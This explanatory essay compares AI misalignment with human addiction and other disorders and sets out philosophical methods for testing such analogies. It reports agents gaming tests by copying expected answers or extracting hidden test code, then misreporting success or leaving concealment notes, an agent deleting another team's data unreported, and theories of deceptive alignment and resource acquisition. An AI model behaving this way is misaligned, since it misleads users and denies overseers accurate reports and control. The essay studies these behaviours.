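# Comparing AI misalignment with human mental disorder: how to make the comparison and test it

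## What is being compared, and why people compare it

Comparisons between AI misbehaviour and human mental disorder use a condition that clinicians have long studied, such as addiction, anxiety or psychopathy, to make sense of a computer system that has done something its makers did not want. For example, someone might compare a man with a heroin addiction, who gets money for the drug by telling his sister he needs to pay the rent, with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A customer has told the agent to repair a piece of software until it passes a set of tests. The agent finds the file of expected answers, copies them in, and reports that the repair works. The man and the agent each got a result in a way that the sister or the customer would have blocked, and each gave a false account of it.

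People usually draw this parallel to learn something about the agent, not just to describe it vividly. Families and clinicians know a fair amount about what tends to accompany addiction, what makes it worse and what helps. If the agent resembles the man in the relevant ways, some of that knowledge might help predict, for example, whether the agent will hide other things too, or whether punishing the false report would work better than making an honest one easier. Judging the resemblance requires knowing something about how an agent comes to behave as it does, which is mostly through training.

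### How training shapes a language model

These agents run on language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The numbers that define the function, often hundreds of billions of them, are called its weights. Training starts with random weights and a huge collection of books, websites and computer code. For each passage, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece of text that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(x | c) over the collection, where x is the piece that came next and c is the text before it. A model that predicts text well has learned grammar, facts and a good deal about how people talk and act in all sorts of trouble, including addiction.

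Training text about AI also affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added invented documents about AI systems to the training text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut a misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A model can therefore act like something described in its training text, which is one reason for caution when its behaviour looks human.

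At this point the model only continues text. Developers next use the same method of prediction to train it on example conversations in which an assistant does what the user wants. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model makes many attempts at a task. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming tasks, according to *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the score has come largely from whether the tests pass and how highly a second model, trained on human preferences, rates the output. An attempt can do well on both measures without being correct. It then gets as much reward as a real solution, and training strengthens whatever produced it.

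A model in use also has a context, which is the text it is currently reading: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its own actions. This text affects the model's replies only while it is in the context. The weights persist across conversations and do not change in ordinary use. A model can therefore have a history in two different ways. A developer can reward it ten thousand times for cheating, which changes the weights, or a user can paste in a story saying that it has cheated ten thousand times, which changes only the context. People have nothing quite like this division. A model also receives no rewards in ordinary use. The man gets his heroin, but an agent that cheats on a customer's task is at most repeating what scored well in training.

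### Misalignment, reward hacking and a case from 2026

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Journalists often use a shorter definition. For example, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) defines misalignment as agents pursuing unintended objectives. The longer definition has the advantage of leaving open whether the system has objectives at all.

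Reward hacking is a narrower term for earning a high training score without doing the intended task. Axios' *AI might need a therapist, too* gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward each time it finishes tidying, and so keeps making messes to clean up. In wireheading, a system goes further and acts on the reward signal itself rather than on what the signal was meant to measure. The robot would be wireheading if it edited its own tally of points instead of making messes and cleaning them up.

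Outside testers seldom see a model's training scores, so they tend to use the word "cheating". METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

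GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR considered none of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR usually scores cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

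GPT-5.6 Sol has also given false accounts of its own behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found, as Forkast reported, that the summaries the model wrote for users frequently played down its cheating or left it out. OpenAI later disclosed that during training the model had many times left itself notes aimed at concealing mistakes or misbehaviour. Forlini quotes one that reads "Be transparent only if asked".

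Such conduct was much rarer in everyday work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that when OpenAI replayed real coding requests from its own staff with the new model answering, about 1 in 400 ended in something a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI attributed this to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to the model reading instructions too permissively. This explanation also compares the model to a human, though here the human is a keen employee who oversteps.

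The choice of human comparison matters because the man with the addiction knows that the money is not for the rent. The evidence that models similarly know they are cheating is mixed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. Every model it analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. When the testers asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. But AISI also saw models consider in their written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then take it.

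Models also differ in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan published a comparison built on 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and filed no report. Anyone who uses a human condition to explain why "AI" cheats also has to explain why the rates differ so much between systems trained in broadly similar ways.

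### How the comparison developed

The link with addiction goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. James Olds and Peter Milner placed an electrode in a reward area of a rat's brain and gave the animal a lever that switched on the current. Rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost interest in food and water, and died early. In 2014 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy connected this work with AI in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. He considers drug use the classic human form of wireheading, but he also applies the term to counterfeiters, companies that pay for good reviews, and students who break into the school's computer to change their grades. All of them obtain the token of value without producing what it represents.

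The student is arguably a closer match for the cheating agent than the heroin user is, because the student's case does not depend on craving. Yampolskiy himself noted that direct brain stimulation, unlike drug use, does not lead to tolerance, and that he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. A clinician would want to consider both points before accepting the word "addiction".

He had only two machine cases, both from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. One night Eurisko began to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it avoided errors by doing nothing until morning. On another occasion, a rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which sharply raised its own rating.

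In 2016 researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for collecting items along the track. It circled endlessly, picking up the same items, and never finished the course. The Next Web (2021) told this story alongside the one about the rats and likened the behaviour to addiction. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy had already proposed modelling harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018). A follow-up, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), tried the idea out on programs playing the video game Snake. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) then sorted AI failures into 32 dysfunctions, modelled on a psychiatric manual and presented explicitly as an analogy. In 2026 researchers began using psychiatric methods, including the clinical interview, on released models. Anyone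 making the comparison now has far more cases to draw on than Yampolskiy did, who had only two anecdotes about one program.

### Four uses, and what each has to show

People use these comparisons to name a behaviour, suggest a hypothesis, predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, or choose a remedy. Each use requires more evidence than the one before, and much confusion arises when people treat evidence that justifies a name as if it also justified a remedy.

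The comparison needs the least evidence when it is used only to name a behaviour. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives agents 200 simple tasks with an obstacle in the way, such as a broken download tool. An honest agent reports the failure, while a deceptive one makes up the file's contents, saves them and tells the user that all went well. The paper's term for this is "upward deception", by analogy with a subordinate deceiving a superior. The name is almost justified if the behaviour fits the description, which can be checked in a log of the agent's actions. But a name can also imply things the log may not show. "Addicted" suggests craving and withdrawal, and "deceiver" suggests an intention.

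A hypothesis also needs some reason to think that the two cases could share a cause. Suppose the man lies because his sister would stop paying if she knew. Agents might similarly leave shortcuts out of their reports mainly on the kinds of task where admitting them would have lowered the score in training. This idea may be wrong, but one experiment could test it. Researchers can run that experiment without believing that the agent is addicted, and the result doesn't depend on the man's case.

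Prediction demands much more of the comparison, because somebody relies on it before the experimental results are in. If the agent is like the addicted man, it should go on cheating even when cheating is penalised, and relapse after a spell of good conduct. If it is like the keen employee, a clearly worded rule should stop most of the cheating. A predictor therefore needs evidence that favours one human case over its rivals, and many findings do not supply it. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic showed in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Someone who favours the addiction comparison could count this as a success, since addictions escalate. So could someone who compared the models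 to a juvenile delinquent, or who made no human comparison and simply expected rewarded rule-breaking to spread.

Predictions can also fail to carry over from one model to its successor. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that it calls very tentative. The experiment used a task with an obvious opening for cheating and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

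Choosing a remedy requires the most evidence, because a remedy changes the system and may make it worse. OpenAI trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *How confessions can keep language models honest* names these reports after a human practice, but only trials on models can show whether the method works. Some remedies that sound sensible for people look risky for machines. A family might punish every sign of a dishonest thought, but METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because doing so would pressure the model to hide its intentions. Behzadan and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of treating AI, but they warn that deleting harmful experiences from a system's memory could leave its behaviour worse than before. Yampolskiy reviewed society's defences against wireheading, including law, religion and rehabilitation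 programmes, and doubted that external rules would work particularly well on intelligent machines.

### Two directions of inference

In all of these uses, the human disorder is the source of the analogy, the better-known case that one reasons from, and the AI system is the target, the case one reasons to. The roles can also swap. Behzadan and colleagues cite temporal-difference learning, a method for training machines by reward, which scientists have used to model dopamine cells in the brain and to study schizophrenia. Behzadan told Axios that research on disordered machines could give deeper insight into human psychopathology.

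Reasoning from machines to people is convenient because a researcher can copy a model, change one thing in its training, and run both copies a thousand times, which no one can do with patients. But the result applies only to the model until somebody checks it in patients, and that step is easy to skip. Yampolskiy remarks in passing that the repetitive stocking of objects by some autistic people may come from a bug in the reward function like the one that traps a program in a loop, but he offers no data on autistic people. Most of what follows concerns reasoning from people to machines, where it is just as easy to skip checking the result in the machine.

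## Writing the comparison down as an argument

A comparison between a person and a machine is easier to judge when it is written out as an argument. The usual form has three lines: the source (the person) and the target (the machine) share features A and B; the source also has feature C; so the target probably has C too. For the man with the heroin addiction and the agent that copied the answer file, the argument might be that both got a result in a way somebody else would have blocked (A), and both gave a false account of it (B). The man has also gone back to heroin each time he promised to stop (C), so the agent will probably go back to cheating after its developers train it not to.

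Writing the argument out like this shows that it doesn't explain why forbidden routes and false accounts should go together with relapse. Plenty of people get money under false pretences once and never do it again. The argument's form doesn't supply the explanation, since bad analogies fit it as well as good ones do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid inferences of this kind.

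Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to judge an analogy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there is no settled way to count properties. A supporter of the addiction comparison could list lying, concealing and misleading as three likenesses where a critic would list one. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century suggestion that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in any other is 0.9. The list is also unlikely to be a random sample, because whoever draws it up has a case to make. And some likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent lines to do so.

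The word "probably" in the conclusion also needs care, because a resemblance can be a good reason to run a test without being a good reason to expect a particular result. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electrical fluid he knew from the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted the electrical fluid, and he wondered whether they would also attract lightning. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. Like his list, many comparisons between AI and mental disorder justify running a test but not predicting its result.

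### Which likenesses count

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in her 1966 study of models and analogies in science, put the source and the target in two columns and sorted the rows into known likenesses, known differences and features nobody has yet checked in the target. Philosophers call these the positive, negative and neutral analogy. A short version of her table for the man and the agent might look like this.

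| | Man with a heroin addiction | Agent that copied the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Got money in a way his sister would have blocked | Passed the tests in a way the customer would have blocked |
| Known likeness | Told her it was for the rent | Reported that the repair worked |
| Known difference | Gets the drug each time he succeeds | Gets no reward in ordinary use |
| Untested feature | Goes back to heroin after a spell without it | May or may not go back to cheating after further training |

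Each row shows how alike the two cases are. The relations down a column are between features of the same case, and Hesse wanted them to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the target lacked something essential to the way the source works. For example, conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so physicists had to stop reasoning about heat as if it were a fluid when experiments showed that heat is not conserved.

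Both of Hesse's requirements look slightly too strict. Franklin's argument was a good one even though he knew of no causal connection between his twelve likenesses and the pull of metal points. Also, a difference can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. The row about rewards, for example, matters a great deal if the man relapses because of what heroin does for him each time, but it matters much less for predicting whether the agent will conceal its next shortcut.

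Psychologists studied the same problem by asking how people understand analogies. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separated attributes, which belong to one thing, from relations, which hold between two or more. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Whether they have the same shape doesn't matter. She added that relations count for more when they belong to a connected system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people who compare the solar system with an atom carry over only the relation "more massive than". Nothing else in the system depends on the difference in heat, whereas the difference in mass is tied to attraction, distance and orbit by the same equations of force, so if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would go round it.

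By Gentner's rule, "both of them lie" is a weak likeness. "Each lies because telling the truth would keep it from something it is after" is a much better one, if true, because it connects several facts by a cause. But a connected set of likenesses can still mislead, and losing a likeness can strengthen an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars, which is freezing, matches Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. Yet the earlier Mars is more likely to have supported life, because cold hinders life.

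There is also some evidence that surface resemblance affects which comparisons people think of. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue for a course of action by comparing the situation with something else. Each situation had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with only 30% when it did not. A clinician who reads about a lying agent may well think of a lying patient for the same reason. The comparison could still be right, but the fact that it comes to mind easily is poor evidence that it is.

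Paul Bartha (2010) first asks for a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature someone wants to carry over to the target. He then asks whether any known difference would stop the same connection from holding in the target. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would take a particular proof about rectangles and check whether everything it uses has a counterpart in three dimensions.

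One short proof for rectangles uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The sides x and y of a rectangle with a given perimeter have a fixed sum, so the square has the largest area. The edges of a box with a given surface area have no fixed sum, so this step fails for them. But the face areas xy, yz and zx do have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, so the cube has the largest volume, as conjectured. Listing similarities between rectangles and boxes would not have shown which step fails or how to repair it.

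John Norton doubts that arguments by analogy have a general form. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each sound analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and watched them grow until they joined the bright part. He concluded that they were mountain tops. On Norton's reading, Galileo relied mainly on the fact that straight rays of sunlight produce the pattern of light and dark on both the moon and the earth, and very little on the resemblance between them. He could equally have compared the moon to a person's head turning in a room lit by a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of it.

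If Norton is right, we find out how good an analogy is by investigating the fact behind it. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which lets them use the friction a fluid meets in a pipe to estimate how fast it loses heat. The equation is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Measurements showed that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow, which engineers couldn't have learned from a theory of analogy.

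Norton's view helps less when nobody knows whether such a fact exists, as is usually the case with AI. Bartha's two demands then help by showing what sort of fact to look for.

### Five steps

Taken together, these ideas suggest a procedure for anyone making such a comparison or judging somebody else's.

1. State the conclusion about the target, narrowly enough that an observation could show it to be false.
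2. List the likenesses that are meant to produce that conclusion, and leave out the rest.
3. Name the link, which is how those features bring about the further one in the source, and give the evidence for it.
4. List the known differences, including the ones an opponent would raise.
5. Ask of each difference whether it cuts the link, leaves it alone or strengthens it.

The relapse argument changes a good deal when written out this way. The conclusion might be that an agent trained out of cheating on coding tasks will start again within some number of new tasks. In people, relapse seems to depend on lasting changes in the brain that allow a single dose, a familiar place or a bad day to set off drug use again. The forbidden route and the false account made the comparison striking, but they play no part in that mechanism, so they come off the list. The agent would need something in its weights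 that survives the corrective training and that a cue could set off. It might have this, since the weights do persist, and an experimenter could look for the cue. But the original incident gives no evidence either way.

### A worked case: addiction and deceptive agents

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner made a much more careful comparison in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Mir-Montazeri has treated patients with addictions as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. The post opens with Dave, a composite of several patients, who began using drugs at 14 and became homeless after fights with his family about his drug use. He repeatedly came back in tears to ask for a few nights on the couch, and his family believed each time that he had changed. He always left within days, taking the money and anything valuable he could carry. Doctors who see this often enough come to judge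 such patients by their actions instead of their words.

The target is an imaginary agent that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. The standard example in AI safety is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that values something people consider almost worthless. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner acknowledge that no pure version of such an agent exists, and they offer addiction as a real-world example of what theorists had predicted about it. Their comparison is therefore between a human condition and a theory, and applying it to the AI agents people actually use takes a further step.

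The theory comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that some intermediate goals, which he called instrumental values, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of these in people with addictions: acquiring resources, developing better technology, and keeping final goals unchanged.

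The score of three out of five is less informative than it looks, because the matches differ in relevance and strength. Only the match on resources matters to someone asking whether an AI system will accumulate resources, and Dave's thefts illustrate that match. The match on unchanged goals is weak, and the post calls it a stretch. The post's evidence is that drug users form a culture that keeps its members using and sets them apart from other people. This has a similar effect to protecting a goal, but in Bostrom's argument an agent protects its goals because doing so helps to achieve them, and the post concedes that individual users probably don't do this on purpose.

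One of the mismatches may not matter. People with addictions do not try to become smarter, and the post suggests this is probably because becoming smarter is harder than getting money. If so, a software system that could easily upgrade itself might behave quite differently from Dave and still fit Bostrom's theory.

Deception is the more important part of the comparison. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner explain it using Dave, who wants drugs while his family and doctors want him to stop. He needs shelter, money or a prescription from them, and they will refuse as long as they believe his goals conflict with theirs. He therefore has a reason to make them believe he shares their goals until he has what he needs. An AI system in the same position would have the same reason. This reason is a proper link in Bartha's sense, since it connects the shared features to the conclusion and could hold in both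 cases.

The post is also candid about the differences, and the last two steps show what each one does to the argument.

One difference concerns the threat of modification. AI researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its goals, and that expects this threat to end at some point. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner see no clear equivalent of that threat in addiction, because nobody is about to change Dave's desires. (A patient under compulsory treatment might be a slightly closer match.) This difference doesn't affect the argument about lying for shelter or money, but it means that Dave's case doesn't support the conclusion that an AI system will fake good behaviour in training to protect its goals.

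Addiction tends to lower a person's cognitive ability as it progresses, which limits how much harm they can do. According to the post, AI systems have no such limit by default. The Antarctic microbes are a useful precedent here, because the decline in ability counteracts harm and is present only in the source. Its absence from the target does not weaken the case for expecting deception, but it does mean that families' experience of addiction may understate how much damage a capable deceiver could do. The post suggests in a footnote that a similar limit might be built by giving a system less computing power as its accumulated reward rises.

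Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also warn that people with addictions are still human, so others can easily imagine their point of view and share most of their norms. An AI system might badly misunderstand an instruction without intending to deceive anyone. A doctor who finds a false statement in Dave's history has good grounds to suspect a lie, but a false statement in an agent's report may come from a misunderstanding. They therefore propose using the analogy only where someone has established that it holds.

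### How single-minded is addiction?

People can easily check the machine side of an analogy closely but accept the human side without checking it, because they feel they know roughly what addiction is like. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe people with addictions as approximately single-minded maximisers, who come to resemble a rational maximiser more closely as the condition progresses. They note that patients can lose interest in food, sex and friends, and that most relapse within ten years of successful treatment.

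These observations come from patients who reached a clinic, though, so they overrepresent people who keep returning for treatment. Other groups do better. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight became addicted again in the three years after they came home. Returning home had taken them away from the places and people connected with the drug, but a maximiser that cared only about heroin would have looked for it at home too.

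People with addictions also respond to incentives. In a treatment called contingency management, clinics give patients vouchers for ordinary goods when a urine test shows no drugs, and trials have repeatedly found that patients stay abstinent for longer while the vouchers last. The simplest explanation is that patients want things besides drugs and that a fairly small, prompt reward can change what they choose, though some might sell the vouchers to buy drugs later.

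The post's account of treatment supports the same conclusion. It lists family, work and religion among the predictors of recovery. It also describes motivational interviewing, in which patients choose cards naming their most important values, such as love or honesty, and discuss how their drug use fits with them. A person with only one value would have nothing to discuss. The post also cites the clinical maxim that addicts lie, but adds in a footnote that they seem to lie only when they stand to gain from it.

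Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model treats addiction as rational choice, but the addict it describes is far from single-minded. In the model, a person's satisfaction at any moment is u(c, S, y), where c is current drug use, S is a stock built up by past use, and y is everything else the person consumes. The model produces addiction because a larger S makes a further dose more attractive. Because satisfaction also depends on y, the person still weighs the drug against other things and cuts down when its price rises. A single-minded maximiser would have a function of c alone. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner get this simpler function by equating utility with drug consumption, and they note that their purpose requires only an attempt to maximise, rational or not.

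A fairer description of the source is that addiction narrows what a person pursues, often severely, and that the narrowing varies with the person's surroundings and the available alternatives. This makes people with addictions a worse model of the paperclip maximiser, but perhaps a better model of real AI agents, whose rate of cheating also changes with the wording of a task. The second claim would need a separate argument.

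### What addiction adds to the argument about deception

The argument about deception is weakened little by dropping the single-minded maximiser, because it never depended on one. It depends on the deceiver having aims that conflict with other people's and needing help that those people would refuse if they knew its aims. An employee who plans to join a competitor, but first wants the company to pay for one more training course, meets both conditions. So does a teenager who needs a lift to a party and says it is a study group. Both have a reason to mislead even though neither has an addiction.

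Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner likewise write that such strategies are not unique to people with addictions, that other animals use them, and that they may occur across most of human culture. To them, addiction is just an especially clear case, which makes it a reasonable choice of illustration. But it adds little evidence beyond the examples of the employee and the teenager. In Norton's terms, the analogy rests on a general fact about planners who have conflicting aims and depend on each other, and Dave is one instance of it.

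A useful check is to remove the disorder from the argument and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument still needs evidence about the machine. It must show that the agent has an aim, meaning that it adjusts what it does to reach some result, that this aim conflicts with the user's, and that an honest report would hinder that aim. AISI's finding that models often described their cheating as allowed is a problem for the argument. If a model doesn't realize that the user would object, it has no reason of this kind to hide anything, and a false report must have some other cause.

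The deletion check can also show that the disorder adds something to the argument. For example, someone might predict that an agent will return to cheating when it encounters a cue from its earlier training, or that it will need ever larger rewards to keep up the same behaviour. The examples of the employee and the teenager wouldn't suggest either prediction. Both depend on what is distinctive about addiction, including the learning theory of how it develops.

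### Steel's circle

A problem arises at the end of the five steps. Deciding whether a difference cuts the link requires knowing how the target works, but someone who knew that could draw the conclusion from the target directly and wouldn't need the source. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls this the extrapolator's circle. He developed the idea for cases like testing chemicals on rats to learn about people. Trott, who reviewed the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, thinks much research on language models faces the same problem.

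*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates the problem with a causal chain. Suppose that X causes Y through Z in the source. To be sure that the same holds in the target, a researcher might check there that X affects Z and that Z affects Y. But those checks would already show that X causes Y in the target, without any evidence from the source.

Steel replies that a partial comparison is often enough. A researcher can first work out the whole causal chain in the source, then compare source and target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every effect has to pass through. If the two agree there, any differences at earlier stages evidently did not matter.

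His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but, as far as experiments showed, not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically feed people the poison to find out. So researchers needed to know whether people are more like rats or mice. The early stage of metabolism is similar in all three species. At the next stage, mice break the poison down very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Researchers also looked at a late stage, where a product of the poison binds to DNA, and studied human cells in the laboratory. On this evidence the rat was the better model. Trott reports that human cells showed even more of the bound product than rat cells, which suggested treating the effect in rats as a lower limit for people.

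The argument about the missing brake in Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's comparison has the same structure. If an AI system really is under the same pressures to deceive as Dave, but lacks the decline in ability that limits him, then the harm he does is more like a minimum for the AI's harm than an estimate of it. Unlike the rat result, which was supported by measurements at a shared stage, the AI claim so far has only this argument to support it.

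Steel's method also works better for explaining an effect that has already appeared in the target than for predicting one that nobody has yet seen there, a distinction Khosrowi draws. With aflatoxin, people had already been exposed and developed cancers, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancers. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to predict whether handing them out in another would do the same. The nets only work if people hang them over their beds, and some communities have used them for fishing. If the second region has never had nets, the charity cannot tell from data collected there how people will use them. It could hand out nets to find out, but then it would no longer need the first region's results.

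AI researchers can often run the experiment on the AI system itself, so they need the human case only to suggest what to vary. To test the idea that agents hide their shortcuts because admitting them would have bad consequences, a researcher can give an agent the same broken tool many times and vary only whether the user has said that an honest report of failure is acceptable. If the rate of false reports stays the same, fear of bad consequences is probably not what produces them.

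The circularity returns when nobody can run the test, as with the question of what a much more capable system would do with real power over its supervisors. Researchers can then take an approach like the toxicologists' and study the stages separately in present models, checking whether a model registers that a user would object and whether this changes what it reports. But the stages may change from one release to the next, as the quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggested.

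Russo (2009) points out in *Comparative process tracing* that even if Steel's method establishes that a cause operates in the target, it may not establish how, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results. An agent might give more false reports when honesty has worse consequences for it because it pursues an aim, because training rewarded such reports, or because it was trained on many stories in which people in trouble lie. The distinction may hardly matter for predicting the next false report, but it matters a lot for choosing a remedy, because changing the consequences of honesty would do little about a habit that no longer depends on them.

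For the harder cases, Khosrowi also suggests asking people what they would do. Villagers can often say whether they would sleep under a net or fish with it, although they may be overconfident or have reasons to mislead. Developers can ask a model the same kind of question, but models did not reliably admit past cheating to AISI's testers, and there is little reason to trust their predictions about their behavior more than their reports of it.

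## Whether a misaligned model is malfunctioning

A doctor who diagnoses a mental disorder means that something in the patient isn't working as it should. Many comparisons between people and machines don't need that claim. The argument about lying for shelter, for example, works whether or not anything is wrong with Dave. Whether a misbehaving AI system is malfunctioning in this sense depends partly on how "disorder" is defined, and psychiatrists have not settled on a definition. The American Psychiatric Association put six definitions into its diagnostic manual, the DSM, between 1980 and 2022, according to *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5*.

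### Two ideas of disorder

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism in the body or mind must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their culture. By this definition, illiteracy in someone who never went to school is not a disorder, even though it is harmful in most modern societies, because no mechanism has failed. Fused toes are not a disorder either, because this failure of development is usually harmless.

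Requiring a failed function guards against calling behaviour an illness just because it is unwelcome, a risk that *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* describes. In 1851, for example, the American doctor Samuel Cartwright invented a disease called drapetomania to explain why enslaved people ran away. An AI developer could just as easily call any model behaviour it dislikes "disordered".

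The requirement of harm raises a different problem, because Wakefield meant harm to the person who has the condition. A misaligned model mostly harms customers and bystanders, and nobody knows whether anything can be good or bad for the model itself. Behzadan and colleagues avoid this problem by including behaviour that harms the environment or society, so nearly all misalignment counts as disorder. But this definition is so broad that it would also classify an ordinary burglar as having a disorder.

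Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, defines mental disorder without referring to functions. He argues that symptoms cause each other directly. For example, a man who thinks other people can read his mind becomes suspicious and avoids them, which leaves no one to correct his belief. If the links are strong enough, the symptoms keep each other going after the original trigger has gone, and this self-sustaining state is the disorder. Normal grief can look exactly like depression, but its symptoms are too weakly linked to sustain each other, so they fade. A lung tumour, by contrast, causes a cough and chest pain separately, so removing it stops both.

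Part of the evidence for the links between symptoms is that they seem to make sense, as when insomnia leads to fatigue. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that critics may not accept intuition as a test of whether one symptom causes another.

A model would have a disorder in Borsboom's sense if its misbehaviours sustained each other. An agent might take a shortcut, write a false report to hide it, and then take more shortcuts to stay consistent with the report in its context. Persistence alone wouldn't show this, because a model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so a bad habit can last for months just because nothing alters it. Stopping one behaviour and seeing whether the others fade would give better evidence. Researchers have begun to look for such links between behaviours inside models.

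### What a trained model is for

To apply Wakefield's definition to a model, we must first decide what the model's function is. For example, whether the boat-racing program that circled instead of finishing was malfunctioning depends on whether its function was to finish the race or to score points. The game gave no points for progress round the course, but the program's trainers assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the boat kept crashing and catching fire as it circled, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

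The program failed at what its designers intended, since it never finished the race, but it succeeded at what training selected for, because the points for hitting targets made circling the best strategy (DeepMind, 2020). Customers could also disagree about whether it worked. A hypothetical customer who wanted to win races would ask for a refund, while one who wanted to top the high-score table would be delighted.

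Wakefield's reasoning supports the answer from training. He takes the function of the heart to be pumping blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, the program circles because circling scored well, so by this reasoning it has no dysfunction. But people usually judge manufactured things by what their makers intended, so a toaster's function is to make toast even if it has never made any. The makers of a trained model choose the data and the scoring but do not design the behaviour, so there is some case for both ways of assigning it a function.

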